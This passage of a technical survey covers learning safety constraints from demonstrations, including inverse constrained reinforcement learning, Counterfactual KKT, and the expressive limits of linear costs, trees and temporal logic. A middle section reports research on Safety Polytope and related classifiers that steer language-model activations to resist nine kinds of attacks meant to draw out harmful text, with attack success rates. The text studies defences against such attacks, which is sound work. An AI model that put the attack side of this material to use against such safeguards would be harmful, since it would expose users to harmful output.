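where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ are the demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy trained under the current cost. The first term raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations, and the second lowers the scores of steps the policy takes. Where both go equally often, the terms cancel. An additional term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids only what it needs to explain the demonstrations.

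Retraining the policy after every small adjustment would take too long, so the learner reuses trajectories from an older policy and weights each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. It stops reusing them when the old and new policies differ too much. Both measures were important for good results.

The alternation matters too. When the researchers trained an ordinary classifier to separate the demonstrations from an unconstrained agent's behaviour, it did much worse. An example in the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests why. An agent in a grid first takes the direct path to its goal. Once the learner forbids that path, the agent finds a second one that the expert also avoided, and this second path is missing from the data of a classifier trained only on the first.

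Anwar and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, which has four legs and a state of 113 numbers. Both robots earned reward for covering distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the true constraint forbade any position below −3. The learner used 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, and produced agents that performed as well as the expert.

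The constraint networks were small, with one hidden layer of 20 units for HalfCheetah and two layers of 40 for Ant. In effect, each learned constraint was a weighted sum of 20 or 40 learned features. But the true constraint was a threshold on one coordinate, which a decision tree could represent with a single comparison. The experiment shows that a network can find the one measurement that matters among more than a hundred, but not that it can learn a complicated boundary.

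### What later neural methods changed

Alternating between learning a policy and learning a cost has since become the standard procedure, and Liu and colleagues use it to define the field. In their summary table, 14 of the 18 entries handle continuous states and actions. Much of the later work fixes weaknesses in the original method, which assumed, for instance, that each action has only one possible outcome. Baert and colleagues' method, which uses learned features, also handles random outcomes.

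Another weakness is that the updates conflict when the agent and the demonstrators pass through the same states. This slows training and can lead the network to forbid safe states. One remedy in the survey identifies steps that are reliably forbidden before training the network.

A network also scores states that neither the expert nor the agent has visited, but those scores are little more than guesses. Several methods therefore estimate a probability distribution for how permissible a step is, instead of a single score. One of them lets the designer choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that should, with that level of confidence, be at least as strict as the true one. The designer can also use it to tell when there are enough demonstrations.

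When the reward is also unknown, infinitely many pairs of a reward and a constraint explain the same demonstrations, so some researchers have gone back to weighted sums. Liu and colleagues describe work by Liu and Zhu that makes both functions linear in their parameters so that the search for the constraint becomes a strictly convex problem with a single solution, though that uniqueness is lost when a network learns its own features.

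### Counterfactual KKT

The alternating procedure has to let a policy take unsafe actions before it can learn what to forbid, which is harmless in a good simulator but not on a real machine. Counterfactual KKT, published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, avoids running unsafe policies by training a constraint network $\hat c$ on safe demonstrations and simulated departures from them. The network assigns positive values to forbidden steps. The learner also needs to know the reward and its gradient with respect to state and action.

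The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. If a skilled driver would earn more by going faster but holds a steady 47, something must be holding the car back. Under the KKT conditions, the pull of the reward at the best permitted behaviour equals the combined push of the constraints and the limits imposed by the laws of motion. A constraint pushes only when the behaviour is exactly at that constraint's limit.

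For each step of a demonstration, the learner penalises four things:

- any imbalance that remains between the reward, the constraint and the motion;
- a positive value of $\hat c$, since the demonstrations are safe;
- a push from a constraint that is not at its limit;
- values of $\hat c$ far from zero, which stops the network from marking every demonstrated step as comfortably safe.

This is an approximation, because in the exact conditions the robot's motion links all the steps of a run. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the exact version, the calculation failed on two of the robots, and the agent's reward fell sharply on the other tasks.

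The departures provide information about behaviour that the demonstrators avoided. The learner takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, makes 64 noisy copies of the actions, and simulates each copy with a model of the robot's motion learned from the same demonstrations. It gives each simulated run of $H=24$ steps a value

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(s_H)$$

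where $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come. Without that last term, a departure could look good by grabbing reward early and ending up in a bad position. The learner keeps the departures that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions in the same model, and trains the network to give each of them a positive average value of $\hat c$.

A short lemma justifies this. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and the motion model and $\hat V$ are exact. If a departure scored higher without breaking the constraint, following it and continuing in the best permitted way would beat the demonstrator, which is impossible. So any higher-scoring departure must break the constraint at some step. The lemma does not identify which step, and training on the average can also raise the values of harmless steps in the same run. In the paper's checks, however, a large share of the steps in the departures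 that were kept were violations.

In four two-dimensional mazes, the network had to learn the shape of a forbidden region. The average overlap between the true and learned regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. The network did best on a disk, at 0.82, and worst on an obstacle attached to a wall, at 0.59.

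The researchers then used five simulated robots. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, on which the final policy broke the true constraint:

| Robot | Forbidden | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot joint bent more than 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
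| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell by between 35% and 97%, although results varied so much between random seeds that the gains on HalfCheetah and Walker are uncertain. Average reward rose on two of the five tasks and fell on the other three. The constraint was supposed to hold on every step, so even 2.8 violations in 1,000 is a failure. The researchers learned the constraint from safe data alone, but to train the final policies they also used 200,000 steps of weaker behaviour, after removing the steps that the constraint rejected.

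These robot tasks are no better a test of complicated constraint shapes than the earlier ones, because each constraint limits only one quantity. The mazes are better evidence that learned features can capture a constraint shape nobody specified.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know the constraint's form in advance. In a separate experiment, they told the learner that HalfCheetah's constraint was a lower limit on position, so it had to learn only the number. From one demonstration, it found a limit of −2.98, close to the true value of −3. The network for the same robot trained on 50 demonstrations and still allowed 54 violations per 1,000 steps. These figures measure different things, but they give good reason to use the form when it is already known. Knowing the form helped less on an Ant with the same limit of −3, where the learner settled on −2.05. The researchers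 linked this error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

### A polytope inside a language model

For text, nobody can write down a list of measurements comparable to speed and distance. But a language model already computes thousands of numbers, called hidden activations, as it reads, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. Chen, As and Krause (2025) built a linear constraint from them in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They called their method Safety Polytope and cited the convex-hull result behind CoCoRL as motivation.

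They describe writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the model is the policy. A safe model should then produce text that is useful and stays within limits.

CoCoRL's own procedure cannot handle this many dimensions. The work that Quickhull does can grow as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions, and two of the models in the study have 4,096 activations per layer, which gives an exponent of 2,048. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the flat boundaries as a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. They represent each text by the activations $h$ at its last token. A small encoder, consisting of one linear layer that replaces negative outputs with zero, turns $h$ into features $\mathbf{f}(h)$. A text counts as safe if it satisfies all $K$ inequalities:

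$$w_k^\top \mathbf{f}(h) \le b_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the weights $w_k$ and the thresholds $b_k$ to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{safe texts}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\kappa + w_k^\top \mathbf{f}(h) - b_k\big]_+ \;+ \sum_{\text{unsafe texts}} \big[\kappa - w_z^\top \mathbf{f}(h) + b_z\big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A safe text adds to the loss unless it satisfies every inequality by a margin of at least $\kappa$. An unsafe text only has to break one of them, number $z$, which the algorithm assigns to it. Safety is thus an "and" of conditions and a violation is an "or", as in the formulas extracted from a decision tree. Two further terms keep the weights small and most of the features at zero.

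The program can also use the polytope to change what the model writes. Before each new token, it checks the activations at one layer. If they lie inside the polytope, it leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change that would move them inside, and the model finishes computing the token from the changed activations. The model's weights stay the same. In practice the program takes only a few steps towards the solution, so the changed activations may still lie outside the polytope.

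### Worse at classifying, better at steering

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three small open models, using nine kinds of attack meant to draw out harmful text. The polytope trained on examples of the three most effective kinds and then faced all nine:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
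| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the scores of the two larger models changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary neural classifier of the same size and used it to steer in the same way. It was better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones:

| Model | Polytope, accuracy | Neural classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
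| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

Yet steering with the polytope gave the better defence. Chen and colleagues credit the polytope's geometry. This is plausible because steering pushes activations into regions not covered by the training texts, where a flexible network can classify them as safe without any basis in the data. A flat boundary behaves more predictably far from the data. But the polytope and the classifier also had different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness.

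The strongest evidence for learned features comes from an experiment that removed the encoder and applied the flat boundaries directly to the model's activations. Without the encoder, 51.5% of attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded on Ministral-8B, compared with 1.7% with it. Both versions used linear inequalities, so adding one nonlinear layer turned almost no protection into a strong defence. The encoder also helped on Llama2-7B but made little difference on Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers suggest that flat boundaries may fit Qwen's activations more easily because there are only 1,536 of them.

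Adding boundaries helped up to a point. Llama2-7B needed about 20 for a nearly perfect defence, and the other two models improved until about 30. Many boundaries stayed inactive during training, which suggests the method had more than it needed.

A low attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is. Under many of the attacks, steering made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text, which may count as a successful defence even though it is useless.

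### Two flat boundaries, or a cone

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues asked how many boundaries the method needs and whether they should be flat. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 categories of harm labelled in BeaverTails, a public collection of texts.

They replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers (here 16,384), most of them zero, and can reconstruct the originals from that list. The program grouped the unsafe texts into clusters in this new space and started with one boundary per cluster. On Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries were best for 12 of the 14 categories, one category needed three, and the remaining one had no result. Accuracy ranged from about 95% to 99%. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, with randomly placed starting boundaries,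 the best number had varied from 5 to 25.

The program chose the "best" number of boundaries by scoring how cleanly the clusters separate, not by comparing accuracies. That score is undefined for a single cluster, so two was the smallest number it could choose. On the smaller model, using fewer boundaries sometimes gave lower accuracy. For texts about child abuse, two boundaries reached 83% accuracy, while five randomly started ones had reached 93%.

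A comparison across models supports the argument for features more directly, because the form of the constraint stayed fixed while the activations varied. Uehara and colleagues trained pairs of flat boundaries on activations from several models and layers. Average accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points between models but only about 3 between layers of the same model.

They then tried cones. A cone has a tip, an axis and an opening angle, and a text counts as unsafe if its features fall inside. At an angle of 90 degrees, the cone opens into a flat boundary, so cones can do everything that flat boundaries can. The head-to-head comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, with both shapes starting from the sparse autoencoder, covers 12 categories. Cones were more accurate in five, flat boundaries in five, and two were ties. Apart from the child-abuse category, where the cone led by 1.7 points, no difference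 was larger than half a point. (The paper's abstract reports 12 wins out of 13 for cones, but that figure compares two ways of starting a cone.)

When a single model with 36 constraints covered all the categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat boundaries reached 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute this gap to scaling, because the program had brought the cones' weights to a common length but not those of the flat boundaries. Their results with cylinders support this explanation. Most of the cylinders shrank to zero radius during training, so each became a slab between two flat boundaries with properly scaled weights, and this model reached 95.0%.

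All of these accuracy tests were in-distribution, using texts from the same English dataset as the training examples. The researchers did not test the classifiers against attacks or use them for steering. Flat boundaries were highly accurate on labelled texts, but using them as a filter for Qwen2-1.5B made the model only slightly safer and considerably less useful. On 482 prompts, the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, while the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

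### Where the guarantee stops

Flat boundaries work well when the features are good. But the guarantee that Lindner and colleagues proved for CoCoRL does not apply to a polytope fitted to labelled texts, even though both consist of linear inequalities. The guarantee relies on each point representing a policy. The point halfway between two safe policies represents choosing between them by coin toss, which is also safe.

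Safety Polytope represents each individual text as a point. The point halfway between the activations of two harmless texts may correspond to a harmful text or to no text at all, and it does not represent a random choice between the two. Safety Polytope therefore assumes that the model and the encoder arrange the safe texts in a convex region, and only testing can support this assumption.

The methods also make different errors. If CoCoRL's assumptions hold and its estimates are accurate, it can reject safe policies but never accept unsafe ones. A fitted classifier makes both errors. In the joint model of Uehara and colleagues, the flat boundaries rejected 6.8% of the safe texts and accepted 5.2% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no comparable theory. Existing results on the number of examples needed to learn a polytope require strong assumptions that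 are hard to check for a language model.

A designer could try to recover the guarantee by freezing a network's features and applying CoCoRL to the feature expectations of policies known to be safe. The proof would hold if the true cost is a weighted sum of the frozen features. An engineer can use knowledge of driving to argue that hand-written features such as "too close" and "too fast" meet this condition, but for a network's features the main evidence would be how well they had predicted safety on past examples.

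## Which safety requirements each form can express

Whether a designer chooses the features or a network learns them, a linear cost has one exact limit. Suppose that two policies have equal feature expectations. Then for any weights $w$,

$$w^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) - w^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_2) = w^\top\big(\mathbf{f}(\pi_1)-\mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big) = 0$$

so both policies have the same expected total cost. Adding more costs doesn't help, because the same subtraction gives zero for each of them. Any collection of linear costs and budgets must therefore accept both policies or reject both, even if one is safe and the other is not.

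### A hazard in the middle of a corridor

Suppose a robot's position $x$ in a corridor runs from 0 to 1, and there is a hazard between 0.4 and 0.6. Policy A puts the robot at either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and keeps it there for the whole run. Policy B keeps it at 0.5. If position is the only feature, the average position is 0.5 under both policies, so any linear cost gives them the same expected cost, even though the robot is never in the hazard under A and always in it under B.

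Adding $x^2$ as a second feature separates them. The cost $x - x^2$ is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.25 at 0.5. On a single step, it exceeds 0.24 exactly when the robot is in the hazard, between 0.4 and 0.6, so a limit of 0.24 on each step's cost would keep the robot out.

A budget on the average is weaker. Policy C puts the robot at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Policy D puts it at 0.5 in three runs out of four, and at 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability in the rest.

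| Policy | Average $x$ | Average $x^2$ | Average $x-x^2$ | Time in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 75% |

C and D have equal feature expectations, so any linear cost on these features gives them the same expected cost, as it did for the earlier pair of policies. Adding $x^3$ or $x^4$ would leave other pairs with the same problem. A feature equal to 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside solves it, but supplying that feature requires already knowing where the hazard is. A decision tree needs only the position as input, because it can express the hazard as a single clause, "$x$ above 0.4 and below 0.6".

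*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a general condition for separating a finite set of good policies from a finite set of bad ones, with each policy represented by its occupancy measure. Some set of costs and budgets accepts all the good policies and rejects all the bad ones exactly when no bad policy lies in the convex hull of the good ones. One cost for each bad policy is then enough, because a flat boundary can separate each bad policy from the hull. A single cost is enough only if the convex hulls of the good and bad policies do not overlap.

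Deterministic policies always meet this condition, as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. Each deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures, so it cannot be an average of others. This guarantee does not carry over to a fixed list of features, where a deterministic policy can be an average of others. If position is the only feature, standing at 0.5 is the average of standing at 0.1 and standing at 0.9. If $x^2$ is added as a feature, that average is $(0.5, 0.41)$ but standing at 0.5 gives $(0.5, 0.25)$, so it is no longer the average of the other two.

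### One feature for every cell

Lindner and colleagues note that one-hot features avoid the problem in a finite world because they make every single-step cost linear. Two policies with equal feature expectations then have equal occupancy measures. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove that when policies choose actions from the current state alone, equal occupancy measures mean equal probabilities for every trajectory. So if one-hot features can't distinguish two such policies, the policies behave identically.

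Dividing features into bins produces too many cells when there are many features. The simulated robots of Baert and colleagues had 20 continuous features, so ten bins for each would give $10^{20}$ cells. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Ten bins are also too coarse for the motorway data. Distances to other cars ranged from 0 to 500, so each bin would be 50 wide, but the tree set the minimum gap at 18.83, inside the first bin.

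A designer can also choose features between the raw measurements and the full grid. Giving each of the 20 measurements ten indicators, one per bin, takes 200 features. A linear cost over these can penalise both low and high values of a measurement, or a range in the middle, but it can't single out a combination such as "fast and close". Adding an indicator for every pair of bins from two different measurements takes 19,000 more features and covers any condition on two measurements, up to the width of the bins. The objection of Baert and colleagues is therefore right about the full grid, but many useful non-linear costs need far fewer features. They do need more demonstrations than a cost over the raw measurements.

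Full expressive power requires many rewards even in small problems. Subramani and colleagues consider objectives that apply an arbitrary function to the expected totals of several rewards. To express every ranking that a function of the occupancy measure could produce, these objectives need one reward for each combination of state, action and next state. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 40,000 rewards.

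### Keeping two seconds behind

A weighted sum is the better form for some rules, such as one requiring a car to stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. If $d$ is the distance in metres and $v$ is the speed in metres per second, the rule is $d \ge 2v$, or $2v - d \le 0$. On a graph of speed against distance, the safe values form a half-space on one side of a sloping line.

A tree that compares one measurement at a time with a number can only approximate the slope with a staircase. Suppose it divides speeds from 0 to 40 m/s into eight bands of 5 m/s and sets a minimum distance for each. If it must never permit a violation, each distance has to be safe for the fastest car in the band. Between 25 and 30 m/s, for example, it must require 60 metres, although a car at 25 m/s needs only 50. Every band therefore requires up to 10 metres too much. This maximum excess in metres is twice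 the band's width in m/s, so reducing it to 1 metre takes 80 bands.

If the designer replaces distance with time headway (distance divided by speed), the tree needs only one threshold, at two seconds. Choosing the right feature also fixed the linear cost in the corridor example.

The motorway rules that Baert and colleagues published are much cruder than a staircase approximation, because they set the same minimum gap of 18.83 to the car ahead for all permitted speeds, from 20.67 to 47.47. If the units are metres and metres per second, the gap is 0.9 seconds at the lowest speed and 0.4 seconds at the highest. A two-second rule would require gaps of 41 and 95 metres. The tree may have reproduced how closely some people drive, but a rule that ignores speed is a poor guide at the highest speeds.

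The half-space describes single steps, and a budget on $2v-d$ would not enforce it because safe steps have negative costs, so long gaps can offset short ones. For example, a car that always drives at 30 m/s, with a gap of 100 metres half the time and 20 metres the other half, has an average cost of zero. Imposing the limit on every step would fix this, as would using $\max(0,\, 2v-d)$ as the cost with a budget of zero.

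Linear costs can also express more requirements when limits apply at every step. Two such limits, one on $v$ and one on $-v$, can keep speed between a minimum and a maximum. Several together can describe any convex region with flat sides. They still can't describe the safe part of the corridor in terms of $x$ alone, because it consists of two separate pieces.

### Combinations, trade-offs, allowances and severity

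The words "or" and "and" make a large difference to a linear cost. A rule against driving too fast or too close forbids each separately, so two costs with two budgets are enough. A rule against driving too fast *and* too close leaves the driver a choice, to slow down or to drop back. Suppose that "fast" and "close" are indicator features and that two drivers behave as follows:

| | Fast and close | Fast only | Close only | Neither |
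|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 50% of steps | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Driver 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both drivers are fast on half the steps and close on half the steps, so their feature expectations are equal. But the first driver breaks the rule by being fast and close at the same time on half the steps, while the second never does. The product of the two indicators distinguishes the drivers because it averages 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

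A linear cost can penalize a dangerous combination of conditions if the designer knows the combination and adds the product of its indicators as a feature. Otherwise the designer has many candidates to check, since 20 indicators form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. This is a strong argument for trees and rules, which can join conditions with "and" and whose learning algorithms search for the combinations. A temporal formula can forbid a combination by placing "always not" in front of it.

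A weighted sum is better suited to expressing trade-offs between risks. In the earlier example with three drivers, CoCoRL learned the constraint $3x_1 + 4x_2 \le 19$, where $x_1$ counts steps that are too close and $x_2$ counts steps that are too fast. Under these weights, four fewer steps of tailgating allow three more of speeding. In the method of Baert and colleagues, each step that breaks the formula adds 1 to the cost, so violations always trade one for one. The usual robustness score for temporal formulas ignores such trade-offs, because "and" takes the lower of two scores and a better result on the other condition doesn't raise it. Where no trade-off is acceptable, the designer should give each risk its own limit.

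A requirement can limit unsafe steps on average or in each run. The intersection tests of Lindner and colleagues allowed a car to be too close on an average of 20% of steps, which a budget on an indicator expresses directly. A tree can define "too close" for the same kind of budget. A temporal formula applies to one run at a time, so it can't refer to an average over runs. It can require that the car be too close on at most 20 steps in every 100-step run. The automaton for this formula needs 22 memory values, one for each count from 0 to 20 and one for "exceeded". A cost on single steps can impose the same limit only if the state includes this count.

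A linear cost can express severity by giving a collision a weight of 50 and a slightly short gap a weight of 1, or by growing with how much a car exceeds the speed limit. A designer could also attach a different cost to each clause of a tree's formula, but recordings of safe driving contain no collisions from which to estimate those costs.

A temporal formula alone has no degrees of satisfaction or violation. Subramani and colleagues show that it can't strictly rank three policies when the policies and the environment are deterministic. Each policy then produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so there are only two possible ranks. Under "never touch another car", a scrape and a fatal crash rank equally. A robustness score adds degrees, but it usually reflects only the worst moment of a run.

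The table applies when the basic measurements are speed, distance and position, and each test in a tree or formula compares one measurement with a number.

| Requirement | Weighted sum | Tree or rules | Temporal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay two seconds behind | Directly, with a limit on every step | With headway as a feature | With headway as a feature |
| Stay out of a region in the middle | With an indicator for the region | Directly | Directly |
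| Never be fast and close at once | With an indicator for the combination | Directly | Directly |
| Accept more of one risk for less of another | Directly | With a different cost for each clause | With a combined total as a feature |
| Be too close on at most 20% of steps, on average | With an indicator for "too close" | Directly, with a budget | No |
| Be too close at most 20 times in any run | With a running count | With a running count | Directly |
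| Treat a crash as worse than a scrape | With an indicator for each | With a different cost for each clause | No |
| Avoid blue until green | With a memory of green | With a memory of green | Directly |

A network can learn the missing indicators, but if its input is only the current state and action, it can't learn to keep a running count or to record that green came earlier.

### Rare disasters and frequent small costs

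When safety is tested by a budget on the expected total of a per-step cost, no form of cost can express a requirement that distinguishes two policies with the same occupancy measure. As in the argument about feature expectations, the expected totals are equal. The policies visit every state-action pair equally often on average, so it makes no difference whether a weighted sum, a tree or a network computes the cost.

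A hypothetical pump decides every minute whether to give a patient one unit of a drug. It has no sensors, treatment lasts 100 minutes, and costs are not discounted. One unit is harmless, but 100 units are lethal. One policy gives every patient one unit. Another gives 100 units to one patient in 100 and nothing to the rest. Both give an average of one unit per patient, so every cost on single steps has the same expected total under both.

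If the two harms were different events, such as scrapes and crashes, a separate cost with a small budget for crashes would solve the problem. But the pump's units are all alike, and only the total dose matters. Both policies rely on something other than the current state, either a memory of the dose already given or a random choice that holds for the whole treatment. This is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' result, which covers only policies without memory.

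Redesigning a cost on single steps cannot make large totals count disproportionately more. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this for rewards in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, and the same argument applies to costs. If two reward functions put all possible trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total under one is a positive constant times the total under the other, plus another constant. A cost on single steps therefore cannot have a total that always equals the square of the original total, or one that follows the exponential or logarithmic curves economists use to describe risk aversion.

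Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments in which only some trajectories are possible, for instance when every state can be reached by only one route and so reveals the past. Designers can exploit this by adding the past to the state. If the state includes the running total $C_t$, they can charge each step

$$(C_t + c_t)^2 - C_t^2 = 2C_t c_t + c_t^2$$

and without discounting these charges add up to the square of the final total. The first pump policy then has an expected cost of 1 and the second has an expected cost of 100, so a budget of 10 separates them.

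Zhao and colleagues use the same idea to limit the highest cost on any step of a run. They add the highest cost before the current step, $M_t$, to the state and count only the increase over it, $\max(c_t - M_t, 0)$. If the costs of four steps are 3, 1, 5 and 2, the increases are 3, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to the peak of 5. A limit on the expected peak is therefore a limit on the expected sum of these increases.

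Limiting the expected peak cost would not help with the pump, where no single step costs more than 1. The expected peak is 1 for the harmless policy and only 0.01 for the lethal one. This measure also averages over runs, so a peak of 100 in one run out of 100 adds only 1 to the average. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the stricter requirement that the highest cost stay below the threshold with probability 1.

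Another option, described in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), is to keep the cost but replace its average with a measure of risk, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst runs. For the worst 5% of patients, the average dose is 1 unit under the first pump policy and 20 units under the second.

When the harm is a yes-or-no event, a budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can limit its probability, but discounting requires a tighter budget. An unsafe step at time $T$ is weighted by $\gamma^T$. To guarantee that the probability of any unsafe step stays below $\delta$, the budget on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps must be $\delta\gamma^T$, as follows from a correction in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a run of 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about $0.00003\,\delta$. If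 $\delta$ is 1%, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe first step exceeds the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the budget is about $0.37\,\delta$, which is much less restrictive.

### Limits after every history

A policy can also keep its expected cost within budget at the start of a run but behave badly after particular events, because other runs lower the average. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected remaining cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur, and the limit may depend on the current state. For instance, a robot that has just entered a narrow passage near people must have a low risk of collision from there on, however small the risk seemed when it set out.

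With a limit of one unit at all times, the lethal pump policy violates this requirement, because the expected remaining dose is 99 as soon as the unlucky patient has received the first unit. The harmless policy satisfies it. But a gamble that takes a single step can also satisfy the requirement. An action with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 1 beforehand, and afterwards there may be no cost left to limit.

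When cost limits vary by state, a policy may need memory to satisfy them without losing reward. In Gan and Mandal's example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where a risky action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in the first starting state and 1 in the other two states. An agent that looks only at the current state must always refuse the risky action, because it might have started in the state with a limit of 0. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action when it began in the other state, which happens in half of its runs.

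Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is efficient in all cases is unlikely to exist. Allowing memory makes the problem easier. Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes which pairs of future reward and future cost are achievable from each state. The agent keeps one such pair as its target and updates it after every step, so it does not have to store its whole history. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for a chosen tolerance in the reward and in the limits.

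Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found none that they considered both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

### Being able to turn back

Other requirements concern what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A cleaning robot that obeys it must not go down a step it can't climb back up, even if it never has a reason to return.

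For a known building, a designer can list the places from which the robot can return and penalize it for entering any other place. Every form of constraint can then use that list as a feature. But if another building has a ramp in place of the step, the list is wrong there. Skalse and Abate prove that for any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as such a requirement does, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what is possible.

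Linear temporal logic does not help, because its formulas describe only what happens during a run. Computation tree logic, a related logic that can refer to alternative futures, can express many statements of this kind. Such statements may be worth the extra effort when a simulator is imperfect. A robot that has learned to avoid places close to danger has some protection if the simulator underestimated the risk, but one that avoids only the danger itself may have none.

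### All keep left, or all keep right

Constraints can express more than a single reward can. Skalse and Abate show that one reward can replace several only if the rule for combining them amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, the rule "maximise the second reward once the first has reached a threshold" cannot be written as a weighted sum, so no single reward ranks policies the same way.

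Miura illustrates the advantage of constraints over a single reward with an example that has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action everywhere, but two constraints can rule that out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10, and the constraints require the second action to account for at least 2 and at most 8 of these. Always choosing the first action gives 0 and always choosing the second gives 10, so both fail, while the acceptable policies fall between 2 and 8. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses the same example.

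The reverse case is impossible. Suppose that a fleet of delivery robots shares a corridor and that every robot runs the same policy. If all of them keep left they are safe, and if all of them keep right they are also safe. If each robot tosses a coin at the start of its trip, robots going in opposite directions will meet head-on. For every cost $c$, the coin-toss policy $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ has the expected total

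$$J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} J_c(\pi_{\text{left}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} J_c(\pi_{\text{right}})$$

If keeping left and keeping right both meet a budget, a coin toss between them meets it too, so no combination of costs and budgets can allow both conventions and rule out the mixture. A single reward has the same problem, because if both conventions are optimal, so is any mixture of them.

Adding the robot's own history to the state does not help, because the equation also holds for costs that depend on a whole trip, including costs based on a temporal formula, and each robot stays on one side for its whole trip. Limits on every step fail too, because every step of the coin-toss policy also occurs under one of the safe conventions. If CoCoRL learned from safe drivers in both Britain and France, it would accept a policy that chose a side of the road at random.

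The equation assumes that the environment behaves the same way whichever policy the robot follows, which is untrue when the other robots follow that policy too. A designer could include the other robots in the model and assign a cost to head-on meetings. The coin toss would then have a higher expected cost than either convention, but the problem would no longer be an ordinary CMDP, because changing the policy would also change the traffic. It is simpler to choose a side in advance. "Keep left" is a condition on single steps, so any of the forms can express it.

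## What safe demonstrations can establish about each form

The more requirements a form can express, the harder it is to learn the right constraint. Safe demonstrations rule out only constraints that would forbid something a demonstrator did. A learner can certify new behaviour as safe only if every remaining constraint allows it, and a more expressive form leaves more constraints that might forbid it.

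Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of safe regions that a form can describe, and $D$ the set of demonstrated points. The learner can certify the overlap of all the regions that contain $D$:

$$\mathrm{Certified}(D) = \bigcap \{F \in \mathcal{C} : D \subseteq F\}$$

Adding regions to $\mathcal{C}$ can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. The three drivers from the earlier example were at A $(1,1)$, B $(5,1)$ and C $(1,4)$. If we treat these simply as three safe points on a graph, the certified region depends on the form:

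| What the true safe region may be | Certified region | $(2,3)$ | $(4,4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box (limits on each feature separately) | The box from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 4 | Safe | Safe |
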